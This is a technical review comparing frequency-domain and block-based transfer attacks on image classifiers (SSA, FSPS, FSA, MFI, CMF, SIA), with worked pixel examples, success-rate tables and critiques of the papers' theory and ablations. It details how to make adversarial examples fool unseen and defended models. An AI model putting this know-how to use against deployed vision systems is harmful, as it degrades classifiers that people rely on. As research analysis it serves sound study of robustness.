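 8  6          10  2        1.2  0.5     12  1      9.5  8.5
 4  2           4  0        1.5  1.0      6  0      3.5  2.5
```

Every changed coefficient affects all four pixels. Raising the average term from 10 to 12 adds 1 to each pixel. Raising the vertical variation from 4 to 6 adds 1 to the top row and subtracts 1 from the bottom row. Lowering the horizontal variation from 2 to 1 subtracts 0.5 from the left column and adds 0.5 to the right. The upper-left pixel therefore becomes 8 + 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 9.5.

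In a full image, changing one coefficient also alters every pixel except those where its cosine is zero. The factor on the average term rescales the brightness of a whole colour channel by up to half. This fits the sample copies that Long and colleagues show, which have altered colours but the same recognisable content.

Unlike M, the noise is not specific to the frequency domain. In the patch, the average coefficient of the noise is half the sum of four independent values, each with variance σ². The sum has variance 4σ², and halving it divides the variance by 4, so the coefficient also has variance σ². The other three coefficients have the same variance. The four coefficients are uncorrelated because the products of their plus and minus signs cancel, and since they are jointly Gaussian, they are also independent. The DCT of the noise therefore has the same distribution as the noise itself,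 and the same holds for any orthogonal transform. Adding the noise to the coefficients instead of the pixels would make no difference. With ρ = 0, SSA simply averages gradients over noisy images.

The noise and the mask mostly affect different parts of the spectrum. The noise typically changes a coefficient by about 16, whatever its size, while the mask changes each coefficient in proportion to its size. In an image 299 pixels square with a mean brightness of 120, the coefficient for average brightness is 299 × 120 = 35,880. The mask can change it by up to 17,940, so the noise is negligible there. If a coefficient for fine texture is only 5, the mask can change it by at most 2.5, and the noise has a much larger effect. So the mask changes coarse patterns most, even though SSA treats every frequency alike.

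### From the copies to the perturbation

SSA uses this transformation in the same averaging scheme as SIM and Admix. In each of ten iterations, it draws new noise and a new mask for each of the N = 20 copies, and computes each copy's gradient with respect to xₜ, the image before the transformation. It then averages the 20 gradients and takes an ordinary I-FGSM step, with ε = 16.

Long and colleagues call this version S²I-FGSM. Adding the running total from MI-FGSM gives S²I-MI-FGSM, and the same transformation can be combined with DIM, TIM or SIM.

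With ten iterations and 20 copies per iteration, the attack requires 200 gradient evaluations, compared with 10 for MI-FGSM and 150 for Admix. On an RTX 3090 graphics card, generating one example took 1.89 seconds with Inception-v3 as surrogate and 3.78 seconds with Inception-ResNet-v2. The DCT and its inverse took about 0.6 seconds of each, so most of the time was spent running the network.

The chain rule shows what the mask does to each copy's gradient. Let G be the surrogate's gradient at the transformed copy. A small change h in the image changes the copy by IDCT(M ⊙ D(h)), and the loss changes by the sum of the products of G and that change. An orthogonal transform preserves such sums, so the sum is the same when computed from the coefficients: each entry of D(G), times the matching entry of M, times the matching entry of D(h). The gradient with respect to the original image is therefore

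∇J(T(x), y) = IDCT( M ⊙ D(G) )

The attack applies the same mask twice, once to the image and once to the gradient. Suppose that in the patch, G is 2 at the upper-left pixel and 0 at the other three. Its four coefficients are then all 1, and multiplying them by the mask gives 1.2, 0.5, 1.5 and 1. Converted back to pixels, the gradient has rows 2.1, 0.6 and −0.4, 0.1. It is now nonzero at all four pixels, so I-FGSM, which uses only the gradient's sign, changes all four instead of just the first.

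However, averaging removes much of this reweighting. The factors in M have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.29, so the average of 20 factors for one frequency usually lies within 0.13 of 1. If G were the same for every copy, the averaged gradient would be close to the gradient without a mask. Most of the benefit presumably comes from differences in G between copies, which arise because the surrogate is nonlinear.

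Long and colleagues' published algorithm passes the gradient back through the DCT, but an implementation can also stop at the copy and average G directly. *GE-AdvGAN* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this in the SSA-style step it uses to train an image generator. The README for SSA's released code, *Spectrum Simulation Attack* (yuyang-long, 2022), covers how to run the attack but not which gradient it uses. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Frequency-based Stationary Point Search* (2023) introduces an attack, frequency-based stationary point search (FSPS), that builds on the same code. The two versions of the gradient probably give similar directions at N = 20, but they could differ considerably at N = 1, where there is no averaging over copies.

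A fixed factor would not average out. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which concerns language models that also accept images, multiplies the gradient's spectrum by (1 − d)ᵖ, where d rises from 0 at the average term towards 1 at the highest frequencies and p sets how quickly the factor falls. This always gives low frequencies more weight, whereas the factors in SSA's mask have the same distribution at every frequency.

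### The results from 2022

Long and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet-style images and six normally trained networks: Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and three ResNets. They included the surrogate in their averages, although every attack fools it nearly every time. The table gives their averages with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, along with the averages over only the five victim networks.

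| Attack | All six networks | Five victims |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 54.5 | 45.4 |
| Variance tuning, with momentum | 72.9 | 67.5 |
| SIM, with Nesterov momentum | 77.0 | 72.4 |
| Feature importance, with momentum | 81.7 | 78.3 |
| SSA, with momentum | 86.6 | 83.9 |

SSA beat its strongest competitor, the feature-importance attack, by 5.7 points on the victims. The feature-importance attack disrupts the internal features that matter most to the surrogate's classification. Momentum was important to SSA's result, since SSA averaged only 56.7% on the same five networks without it.

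Variance tuning is the most useful comparison when accounting for computation. It corrects each gradient using gradients at 20 random nearby images, so ten iterations take about 210 gradient evaluations, slightly more than SSA. SSA's 16-point lead over variance tuning therefore can't be due to extra computation. Its lead over MI-FGSM is less informative because SSA uses twenty times as many gradients as MI-FGSM.

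SSA also had the highest average success rate with each of the other three surrogates. Its best average, 92.7%, came with ResNet-152, but two of the victims were smaller ResNets, which it fooled about 97.5% of the time. Its success rate on the three Inception-type networks was between 86% and 88%.

Long and colleagues combined attacks against defended models. TI-DIM combines DIM with momentum and TIM's gradient smoothing. The figures are success rates averaged over nine defences. Three are adversarially trained networks, and the other six include JPEG compression, random resizing and padding, and purification.

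| Surrogate | TI-DIM | Admix + TI-DIM | SSA + TI-DIM | SSA + SIM + TI-DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 39.0 | 66.1 | 74.7 | 79.3 |
| Inception-v4 | 36.2 | 69.4 | 73.8 | 82.2 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 44.2 | 79.0 | 78.2 | 87.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 51.4 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 86.7 |
| All four together | 72.6 | 89.8 | 92.2 | 95.4 |

With Inception-v3 as the source model, adding SSA to TI-DIM raised the success rate from 39.0% to 74.7%, but it also multiplied the number of gradients by 20. Admix is a better baseline because it averages over 15 copies. SSA beat Admix by 8.6 points with Inception-v3 as the source and by between 4 and 5 points with Inception-v4 and ResNet-152, but Admix did slightly better with Inception-ResNet-v2.

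The 95.4% success rate in Long and colleagues' abstract comes from four surrogates and several combined attacks, so it doesn't measure SSA alone. Admix with TI-DIM reached 89.8% from the same four networks. The combined version of SSA was not the best against every defence. One defence, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy versions of an input and takes a vote. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the combined version fooled a model defended this way 71.0% of the time, while a competing attack that spreads excess perturbation to neighbouring pixels reached 74.9%.

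In Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, SSA appears as SSM and averages 68.7% over a different set of models and defences.

SSA seems to need a fairly large perturbation budget. Jin and colleagues report that SSA had a success rate of only 24.02% on Inception-v3 with ε = 1, while MI-FGSM reached 87.80% at the same limit. They left SSA out of their main comparison because it is designed for transfer, and their experiments gave the attacker full access to the target. Part of the reason for the low rate may be that a mask changes the copies far more than ε = 1 allows the finished example to change, so the gradient is averaged over images that the attack can't reach.

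### What the ablations isolate

To find out how much the DCT contributes to SSA, Long and colleagues ran an ablation that removed the DCT and its inverse, so the mask multiplied pixels instead of coefficients. Transfer fell with all four surrogates. With Inception-v3, the average success rate dropped by 15.0 percentage points.

This experiment controls for the average size of the change, measured as the sum of squared pixel changes. An orthogonal transform preserves the sum of squares, so a mask of independent factors changes the image by the same average amount whether it acts on pixels or on coefficients. Only the form of the change differs. Applied directly to the pixels of the small patch, the earlier mask gives 9.6 and 3 in the top row and 6 and 2 in the bottom row. In a photograph, multiplying each pixel by its own factor adds heavy grain, while masking coefficients mainly changes brightness,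 colour and smooth shading.

The experiment therefore shows that random factors work better on frequencies than on individual pixels. It doesn't show that frequency transformations are better than spatial ones in general, because pixel-by-pixel scaling isn't the best spatial transformation. It adds grain to an image, while resizing, shifting and rotating do not.

A second ablation applied the DCT separately to square blocks of the image, as JPEG compression does. Success rates rose with block size, from 8 × 8 pixels upwards, and were highest when one block covered the whole image. This agrees with the result of removing the DCT, which is equivalent to using one-pixel blocks because the DCT leaves a single pixel unchanged. Masking the DCT of small blocks is closer to masking pixels, and it scales the brightness of each block separately, which creates visible edges between neighbouring blocks.

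Neither ablation shows how much of the gain comes from brightness alone. In an image with a mean pixel value of 120 and a standard deviation of 60, the average term accounts for 80% of the sum of squares, so on average it accounts for 80% of the change the mask makes. SIM already rescales brightness, but by fixed factors that darken all three colour channels equally. Masking every coefficient except the average term would separate the effect of brightness from that of the other frequencies. Long and colleagues instead tested the noise and the whole mask separately, and found that each improved transfer and the two worked best together.

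They also varied the three settings, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate:

- For the noise, they tried standard deviations from 0 to 36. Success on normally trained victims rose until 16 and then tended to fall.
- For the mask, success peaked at ρ = 0.5. Stronger masks lowered it, which they attribute to excessive changes to the image.
- For the number of copies, one gave the worst transfer. Success rose quickly at first, then slowly above N = 20.

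Fewer copies may be enough in other settings. *Vulnerabilities in AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) describes a related attack on classifiers that distinguish generated images from real ones, and reports diminishing gains above N = 5. It also compares the DCT with the Fourier transform and wavelets. All three worked well, and wavelets worked best, so the benefit probably doesn't depend on the DCT's cosine patterns.

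The choice of frequencies seems to matter more. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) found that SSA performs best when it transforms the full spectrum, although the paper's own variant, SSA+, perturbs the high frequencies. The paper also warns that averaging over several copies can make comparisons between attacks unfair.

### Does the theory explain the results?

Long and colleagues want the surrogate's saliency map to resemble the victim's, and they introduce the random mask with a lemma. If B₁ and B₂ are square matrices of the same size and B₁ is invertible, then some matrix C satisfies B₁C = B₂, namely C = B₁⁻¹B₂. If B₁ is the surrogate's saliency map and B₂ is the victim's, multiplying B₁ by C converts the surrogate's map into the victim's.

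But such a matrix exists for any two maps, even if the networks are unrelated, so its existence doesn't show whether attacks will transfer. Finding it also requires the victim's map, which the attacker doesn't have. Long and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the surrogate's map may not be invertible. They then replace C with random noise and a random mask, but the lemma doesn't imply that random choices come close to C.

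Random draws are unlikely to produce a suitable mask, because a 299×299 colour image has 268,203 coefficients, each with its own factor, and the attack draws only 200 masks in total. The mask alone also can't reverse a sign, since SSA's factors are always between 0.5 and 1.5. For example, if an entry is 2 in the surrogate's map and −3 in the victim's, the factor linking them is −1.5, which is outside that range.

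The proof in Long and colleagues' supplement takes account of the other way in which the transformation affects the map. It gives the new saliency map as

S′ = (S + K′) ⊙ M

where K′ is the change in the surrogate's response caused by altering the image. K′ can reverse signs, so S′ can differ from S in ways that the mask alone can't produce. The proof relies on Lagrange's mean value theorem, which doesn't hold in the stated form for a gradient with many entries, but a version that averages along the path between the two images does hold, and the conclusion survives.

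The proof shows only that the new map can be different. Darkening or shifting an image also changes the surrogate's gradient and gives its own K′. To explain transfer, the proof would have to show that SSA moves the map towards those of other networks, but none of its terms depend on another network.

The plots come closer to testing this. Long and colleagues averaged the saliency maps over all images for SSA with five copies, SIM with five and Admix with fifteen. SSA's map extends over a wider range of frequencies and covers nearly all the areas prominent in the other networks' maps. This is evidence that SSA changes the surrogate's response across the spectrum more than the two spatial methods do. Krishnamachari and colleagues' measurements of input gradients independently support the premise that networks respond differently across the spectrum.

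However, a map with large values everywhere would cover all the others without resembling them. Long and colleagues give no numerical measure of similarity. They also do not compare two separately trained copies of one network, which would show how much the maps vary when the architecture stays the same. A direct test would measure how closely SSA's averaged gradient matches each victim's gradient on each image, and whether the attack succeeds more often where the match is closer.

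## What do stationary point search and later frequency attacks add?

SSA computes its gradients at randomly altered copies of the current image. Later frequency attacks change where the search starts, how they combine the copies' gradients, or how they alter the copies. Most of their papers report higher success rates than SSA, but the experiments often also change the momentum, smoothing or other settings, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the new idea.

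### Stationary point search

*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Frequency-based Stationary Point Search* introduced FSPS in 2023. A stationary point is an image where the gradient of the loss is zero. It can be a maximum, a minimum or a saddle point, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

FSPS has two stages. It first looks for a stationary point xₛ, where ∇J(xₛ, y) = 0. It then searches the neighbourhood of xₛ in the frequency domain and uses the result to set the final direction of the perturbation. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DMS*, describe the second stage as applying the DCT and perturbing the result to find the frequencies that matter most to the attack. Since FSPS builds on SSA's code, the neighbours are probably SSA's copies. If the attack averages their gradients as SSA does, the direction is

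d = sign( (1/N) · Σᵢ ∇J(Tᵢ(xₛ), y) )

The second stage is necessary because I-FGSM can't move from a point where the gradient is zero. For example, the loss J(u) = 2u² − u⁴ has slope 4u − 4u³, which is zero at the local minimum u = 0 and at the maxima u = 1 and u = −1. An attack that starts at 0 stays there. If it starts at u = 0.1, where the slope is 0.396, it moves toward the maximum at 1, and if it starts at u = −0.1, where the slope is −0.396, it moves toward the one at −1. This fits the stated aim of FSPS, to reach several local optima from one starting point.

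But the average of those two slopes is zero. The same thing happens in an image with many pixels, because close to a stationary point the gradient changes roughly in proportion to the displacement, so opposite displacements give opposite gradients. Starting from a maximum is no easier, since the gradients at nearby points lead back to it. The search therefore has to select particular neighbours or reach far enough that the gradient no longer changes in proportion to the displacement. SSA's copies do reach far, given how much they can change an image's brightness, so it may not matter much whether the starting point was exactly stationary.

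The FSPS abstract and the code's README don't specify the first stage's tolerance for a "zero" gradient, the number of steps in its search, or the kind of stationary point it should find. Neither do the summaries in *DMS* and in *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The tolerance matters because a photograph that the surrogate classifies with near certainty already has a loss close to zero, its lowest possible value, and therefore a tiny gradient. With a loose tolerance, the original image would count as a stationary point.

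### How much better than SSA is it?

The FSPS README has commands for four surrogates (Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152) and 1,000 images. It lists the same four networks and five adversarially trained ones for testing.

*DMS*, which has the same first author, studies how saving an image as whole-number pixel values weakens an attack, and compares FSPS with other attacks on this basis. The table gives average success rates in per cent after dropping the fractional part of each pixel value. GRA, the gradient relevance attack, corrects each gradient using the gradients of nearby images, and DANAA disrupts the internal features that most influence the surrogate's output.

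| Surrogate | Victims | SSA | GRA | DANAA | FSPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 5 normally trained | 84.2 | 83.7 | 90.1 | 89.0 |
| Inception-v3 | 3 adversarially trained | 69.7 | 59.8 | 59.6 | 78.4 |
| Inception-v4 | 5 normally trained | 84.8 | 83.3 | 89.3 | 88.4 |
| Inception-v4 | 3 adversarially trained | 70.3 | 62.0 | 63.1 | 77.0 |

FSPS beats SSA by 4 to 5 points on normally trained victim models and by 7 to 9 on adversarially trained ones. FSPS has the best results on the adversarially trained models, but DANAA is about a point ahead of it on the normally trained ones.

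The FSPS abstract claims much more, with an improvement of 4.7% for normally trained models and 53.1% for adversarially trained ones. It doesn't name the baseline or say whether these are percentage points or relative improvements. The first figure fits the table's gain over SSA under either reading. The second can't be a gain over SSA in points, because FSPS scores about 78% on adversarially trained models and SSA would have needed to score about 25%. An attack that scored so low there would also trail FSPS by far more than 4.7 points on normally trained models, so no single baseline in *DMS* fits both figures as points.

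A relative gain over a plainer version of SSA fits better. Weng, Luo and Li (2024), in *Exploring Frequencies via Feature Mixing and Meta-Learning for Improving Adversarial Transferability*, ran SSA with momentum as the only addition. With Inception-v3 as surrogate, it averaged 49.3% on the same three adversarially trained networks, 20 points below its score in *DMS*, though the two studies' scores on normally trained victims are nearly the same. On the adversarially trained networks, the FSPS scores in *DMS* are higher than Weng and colleagues' SSA scores by 59% with Inception-v3 as surrogate and 54% with Inception-v4. On the normally trained victims that both studies used, they are 5% and 3% higher.

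The two figures in the abstract are therefore probably relative improvements over SSA with momentum, although this inference combines results from separate experiments. If so, the 53.1% figure corresponds to a gain of somewhat under 30 percentage points, and the gain over the stronger version of SSA in *DMS* is much smaller.

The difference between the two versions may come from TIM's gradient smoothing, which helps against defences. The README's sample command combines SSA with DIM, TIM and momentum, and its FSPS commands select TIM. If the 2023 comparison used smoothing for FSPS but not for SSA, smoothing could account for much of the 53.1%.

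### Separating the two stages

To measure the stationary point's contribution, an ablation would need to run the same frequency search from the original image and from the stationary point, with the same copies, momentum and smoothing. It would also need to run an ordinary gradient attack from both starting points, because a better start might help any attack. Finding the stationary point takes extra gradient computations, so SSA should get enough extra copies or iterations to match.

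Even then, an advantage for FSPS might come from exploring before the attack rather than from stationarity. In *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, MI-FGSM had an average success rate of 55.6% with VGG-16 as surrogate. Running five preliminary iterations to initialise the momentum raised it to 60.7%, and accumulating the initial momentum around five random nearby images raised it to 64.4%. Neither procedure looks for a stationary point, yet both gains are at least as large as FSPS's lead over SSA on normally trained victims. A third starting point, as far from the original image as the stationary point but with a large gradient, would test whether stationarity matters.

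Tuning can also produce gains of this size. In the same paper, variance tuning with momentum rose from 69.5% at its usual settings to 73.8% at its best ones. A new attack with carefully chosen settings could therefore beat SSA at its defaults by 4 points even if its method were no better.

Kouni and colleagues object that the design of leading frequency attacks has no theoretical justification. This objection applies to the first stage of FSPS, because a stationary point of the surrogate's loss may not be a stationary point of the victim's loss.

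### Combining the pixel and frequency gradients

FSA, the frequency and spatial consistency attack that Jin and colleagues introduced in *Leveraging Information Consistency in Frequency and Spatial Domain for Adversarial Attacks*, makes no random copies. At each iteration it computes one gradient with respect to the pixels and another with respect to the DCT coefficients, which it converts back into pixels. A mask m is 1 at every pixel value where the two gradients have the same sign and 0 elsewhere. FSA then updates the image in two steps:

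x̃ = x + α · m · sign(∇J(x, y))

x′ = x̃ + α · (1 − m) · sign(∇J(x̃, y))

It first moves the pixels on which the gradients agree, then recomputes the gradient and moves the rest.

However, an orthogonal DCT makes the two gradients identical, so their signs agree everywhere, the second step does nothing, and FSA is the same as I-FGSM. The gradients can differ only if the base attack modifies one of them, the transform is not exactly orthogonal, or there are rounding errors.

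Jin and colleagues saw this pattern when they added FSA to five attacks and tested them on nine networks, with a budget of 1 and five iterations. The average gain was 0.2 points each for I-FGSM and PGD, which use the plain gradient. It was 1.1 points for MI-FGSM, 5.7 for DIM and 18.9 for TIM. These three attacks don't follow the plain gradient, so the signs can differ. The overall average gain of 5.2 points comes almost entirely from DIM and TIM.

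FSA also computes more gradients per iteration, but that probably doesn't explain the gain for TIM, which was still 17.2 points when both versions ran for 16 iterations. The gain may instead come from FSA undoing some of the damage that TIM's blurring causes when the attacker has full access to the target. Replacing the frequency gradient with an ordinary, unblurred pixel gradient would test this. If the gain stayed the same, the DCT would be unnecessary.

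All these experiments attack the surrogate itself, so they give no evidence about transfer. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via High-Frequency Augmentation and Hierarchical-Gradient Fusion* (2025) presents an unrelated transfer attack that is also abbreviated FSA. Against defended victim models, the paper reports average success rates 2.8 to 19.1 points above those of BSR, an attack that shuffles and rotates blocks of the image.

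### Adding the gradient of the unaltered image

The frequency-guided sample relevance attack (FGSRA) stays closer to SSA. As Wang and colleagues describe it in their 2026 benchmark, each iteration combines the gradient of the current image with those of its neighbours in the frequency domain, in order to escape a "model-sensitive region". A combination of this kind has the general form

g = w · ∇J(x, y) + (1 − w) · (1/N) · Σᵢ ∇J(Tᵢ(x), y)

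where w is the weight of the unaltered image. If the neighbours are SSA's copies, w = 0 gives SSA and w = 1 gives an ordinary gradient attack.

FGSRA adds the gradient of the unaltered image to SSA. Varying w while keeping the neighbours the same would isolate the effect of this gradient. It isn't obvious that the extra gradient should help, since DIM transfers best without it.

Results for GRA, which combines gradients in a similar way but takes its neighbours in pixel space, are mixed. In Weng and colleagues' tests with Inception-v3 as surrogate, GRA scored 83.2% on three normally trained victims, against 85.6% for SSA, and 53.5% on three adversarially trained ones, against 49.3%. Both attacks used 20 neighbours per iteration, but they differ in how they choose the neighbours and how they weight the gradients, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters.

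### Perturbing only the high frequencies

SSA+, the variant of SSA in *Bag of Tricks*, makes its random changes mainly in the high frequencies, which carry edges and texture. SSA's mask changes coarse patterns most, so SSA+ removes most of the variation between copies.

This makes SSA+ a useful test of why SSA works. If varying the fine detail were enough, the surrogate's response to texture would be the main obstacle to transfer, and the large changes in brightness would be unnecessary. In the same paper, however, SSA itself does best when it transforms the full spectrum, which is evidence against this. An experiment could isolate the choice of band by comparing masks on low, high and all frequencies while keeping the size of the average change the same. Otherwise a high-frequency mask would also be much weaker.

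### Borrowing high frequencies from other images

Mixed-frequency inputs (MFI) replace an image's fine detail with that of another. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples Through Mixed-Frequency Inputs*, start from the idea that normally trained networks associate particular fine textures with particular classes, and that a perturbation overfits to the surrogate by exploiting those associations. They use the Fourier transform F to split an image into low and high frequencies. The "hard" version of MFI is

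T(x) = F⁻¹( F_low(x) + F_high(z) ) + ξ

where z is an image from another category and ξ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 32, twice as strong as SSA's. The "soft" version keeps a random share of the original's own high frequencies. At each iteration, MFI combines three borrowed images with SIM's five brightness levels. That makes 15 gradients, or 150 over ten iterations, compared with SSA's 200.

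Qian and colleagues derive the formula from Admix, which adds a weak copy of the whole image z to x. They drop the high frequencies of x, use those of z at full strength, and replace the weak low frequencies of z with noise. They justify the noise by saying that Gaussian noise has most of its energy at low frequencies. But Gaussian noise, like SSA's noise, is on average equally strong at every frequency, so adding it is better understood as a second transformation.

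The borrowed detail is also unlikely to matter much under the published settings. MFI counts a wave as high-frequency if it completes more than 100 cycles across an image 299 pixels wide, so it exchanges only patterns that repeat in less than about three pixels. This band contains 65% of the coefficients but usually very little of a photograph's visible content. The noise alone typically changes each pixel value by about 26 in this band, which would mask the borrowed texture in most photographs.

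Even so, both parts seem to contribute. When Qian and colleagues added the components one at a time in an ablation, the borrowed frequencies mainly improved transfer to normally trained networks, the noise mainly improved transfer to adversarially trained ones, and the full combination did best. But varying the strength of the exchange in the soft version made little difference. If the image's own fine detail were the main cause of overfitting, keeping more of it should have noticeably reduced transfer.

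The size of MFI's advantage over SSA is also doubtful. With Inception-v3 as surrogate, the soft version of MFI fooled ResNet-50 82.4% of the time, compared with 40.3% for MI-FGSM and 38.2% for SIM. SIM normally does much better than MI-FGSM, so Qian and colleagues probably ran it without momentum. They may have done the same with SSA, which they label S²I-FGSM, the name of the version without momentum. MFI uses momentum, which makes a large difference to SSA. Zhu and colleagues report 82.5% for SSA with the same surrogate and victim, almost identical to MFI's rate. The experiments were separate, but the results give little reason to think that MFI transfers better than SSA to normally trained networks.

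One could test whether the borrowed content matters by replacing the texture of the other image, z, with random texture of the same strength at each frequency, while keeping MFI's noise, momentum and number of copies. If the original MFI still did better than this version, its advantage would depend on what z shows.

### Looking ahead with low frequencies

Cross-frequency meta-optimization (CMF), Weng and colleagues' attack, changes what happens inside the surrogate as well as the input. A wavelet transform first splits the original image into a low-frequency part and a high-frequency part. The attack passes both through the surrogate and stores the features, which are the arrays of numbers that each layer produces. Whenever it later evaluates an adversarial image, it picks one layer at random and replaces that layer's features with a mixture:

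a · f(x_low) + b · f(x_high) + c · f(x′)

Here f(x′) denotes the features of the adversarial image, and a, b and c are random weights that sum to 1. The mixture restores evidence for the correct class, so the perturbation has to overcome it.

Weng and colleagues tried two versions. Feeding the surrogate the whole adversarial image worked better against normally trained victims, and feeding it only the image's low-frequency part worked better against adversarially trained ones. Using one version for the early iterations and the other for the late ones improved results on one group at the expense of the other. CMF instead uses both in each of its ten iterations:

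1. From the current image, it takes ten trial steps that raise the loss on the low-frequency part. It keeps all ten trial images.
2. It computes the gradient for each whole trial image and averages the ten gradients.
3. It returns to the current image, adds this average to the gradient from the trial steps, and takes one real step along the sign of the sum.

CMF requires 20 gradients per iteration, the same as SSA. On the same graphics card, CMF took 714 seconds to process 1,000 images and SSA took 741, so extra computation can't explain a difference between them.

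Weng and colleagues' ablation is the clearest discussed here because it changes only which version each stage uses. The table gives average success rates against three normally trained and four adversarially trained victim models, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate.

| Trial steps | Averaged gradients | Normally trained | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | Whole image | 90.9 | 61.0 |
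| Low frequencies | Low frequencies | 85.9 | 78.7 |
| Whole image | Low frequencies | 91.5 | 62.4 |
| Low frequencies | Whole image (CMF) | 89.0 | 79.6 |

Using low frequencies for the trial steps adds almost 19 points on adversarially trained victims and loses about 2 on the others. Using them only for the averaged gradients adds very little, so the trial steps seem to determine which kind of victim the attack works against.

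These figures also help explain CMF's lead over SSA. On the three adversarially trained networks on which Weng and colleagues tested both attacks, SSA scored 49.3%, CMF without low frequencies 58.1%, and full CMF 77.5%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore comes from low frequencies and one-third from the feature mixing and the look-ahead. On normally trained victims, full CMF led SSA by only about 3 points, all of it from the feature mixing and the look-ahead.

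CMF altered the low-frequency part of the images 1.8 times as much as SSA did, although its perturbations were only 2% larger overall. This fits the earlier evidence on adversarially trained networks, but it may also make the perturbations easier to see, as in Sharma and colleagues' experiments.

### Training a perturbation generator

Frequency randomisation can also be part of training. In *FACL-Attack* (2024), Yang, Jeong and Yoon train a generator network that produces a perturbation in a single pass, so the attacker doesn't need an iterative search for each image. They want the generator to work even when the victim model uses a different kind of image and a different architecture.

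During training, the attack randomly changes the input's low and high DCT coefficients, which are expected to vary most between datasets, and leaves the middle band alone. A second loss term pushes apart the middle-frequency features of the clean and perturbed images.

Unlike SSA, the method restricts the random changes to chosen bands and uses them to train a generator instead of to perturb one image. Training the same generator with SSA's full-spectrum changes, while keeping the second component of the loss, would isolate the effect of the choice of bands. Comparing the finished generator with SSA wouldn't be enough, because the generator also benefits from training on many images.

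## How does the structure invariant attack work?

The structure invariant attack (SIA) changes each block of an image copy separately, whereas SSA changes the whole image at once. Wang and colleagues argued that whole-image changes, including those in SSA and Admix, make the copies too similar because they preserve the relations between the parts of the image.

The structure invariant attack starts from SIM, which multiplies every pixel by the same factor. Halving an image's brightness, for example, leaves it looking much the same. Giving each block its own factor produces a patchwork of lighter and darker areas that looks far less like the original, though a person can still recognize it.

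### What counts as structure

Wang and colleagues split an image randomly into s × s blocks and call the centre of each block its anchor point. They define the image's structure, which the patchwork preserves, as the relative positions of these anchor points.

Suppose an image is 300 pixels wide, with vertical cuts at 90 and 210. The three columns of blocks are then centred at 45, 150 and 255. Flipping, darkening or blurring the pixels inside a block doesn't move these centres, so the structure stays intact. Only moving or resizing a block would break it. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) introduces BSR, an attack that breaks the structure by shuffling the blocks.

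The definition is based on the idea that people recognise things partly by how their parts are arranged. A dog's body, for example, is between its head and tail, and its legs are under its body. Wang and colleagues conclude that both people and networks can still recognise an image after SIA has changed its blocks.

The definition doesn't guarantee that the copies stay recognisable, because it ignores what the blocks contain. Filling all nine blocks with random noise would also preserve the structure, but nobody would recognise the dog. Whether the copies stay recognisable depends on how mild the operations are. Wang and colleagues show sample pictures but don't measure how often networks classify the copies correctly. The definition also preserves only the arrangement of the blocks, so a dog's head that fits inside one block can end up upside down.

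Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) make a similar objection in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink*. They say SIA does little to protect the image's overall meaning, and they criticise its unconstrained random cuts. These cuts often produce very narrow strips. If two cuts fall independently and uniformly across the width, there is a (1 − 0.3)², or 49%, chance that all three columns are wider than a tenth of the image. About half of all splits therefore have at least one column narrower than that, and the same goes for rows.

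### The ten operations

SIA picks one of ten operations at random for each block. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1.

| Operation | Effect on the block | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical shift | Slides the pixels up or down | Less than the block's height; pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the other |
| Horizontal shift | Slides the pixels sideways | Less than the block's width, with the same wrapping |
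| Vertical flip | Swaps top and bottom | None |
| Horizontal flip | Swaps left and right | None |
| Rotation | Turns the block about its centre | 180° only |
| Scaling | Multiplies all pixels by one random factor | Factor between 0 and 1 |
| Noise | Adds a random value to each pixel | Values between 0 and 1, with the result clipped to 1 |
| Resizing | Shrinks the block, then enlarges it again | Returns to the original size |
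| DCT | Removes fine detail | The highest 40% of frequencies |
| Dropout | Sets random pixels to 0 | 10% of pixels |

Wang and colleagues say that they limited some operations to avoid losing information. For example, they rotate blocks by 180°, which keeps every pixel, because a 45° rotation would push the corners out of the block. Shifts wrap around for the same reason. The rotations, shifts and flips only rearrange pixels, so they are reversible.

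The last four operations in the table lose information. The noise, as the paper describes it, is surprisingly strong. Half the time, the added value is 0.5 or more, which turns a mid-grey pixel (0.5) completely white. SSA's noise has a standard deviation of only about 0.06 on this scale.

### One copy, step by step

Take a photograph of a dog that stands facing left, with s = 3. Its head is in the left block of the middle row, its body in the centre, its tail on the right and its legs in the block below the body. SIA might draw these operations:

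```
horizontal flip    rotation          scale by 0.5
scale by 0.8       vertical shift    noise
dropout            rotation          resizing
```

The head becomes slightly darker. The body shifts within its block, and the strip pushed past one edge reappears at the opposite edge. The tail is grainy and the legs are upside down, but they are still under the body. The background and fur no longer line up where the blocks meet.

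Choosing one of ten operations for each of the nine blocks gives a billion possible combinations, compared with only ten if the attack applied one operation to the whole image. The random cuts, shifts and scale factors add further variation.

The top row shows what happens to the pixels. For simplicity, each block has only four pixels, and the values are on an arbitrary scale.

```
            flip       rotation    scale by 0.5
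original    8  6        5  5         2  6
            4  2        9  1         8  4

copy        6  8        1  9         1  3
            2  4        5  5         4  2
```

SIA feeds the copy to the surrogate and traces the gradient back to the original pixels. Suppose the gradient at the copy is 2 at the upper-left pixel of each block and 0 elsewhere. In the flipped block, the upper-left pixel came from the upper right of the original, so the 2 goes to the upper right. In the rotated block, it goes to the lower right. In the scaled block, it stays at the upper left but shrinks to 1, because a change in the original pixel produces only half that change in the copy.

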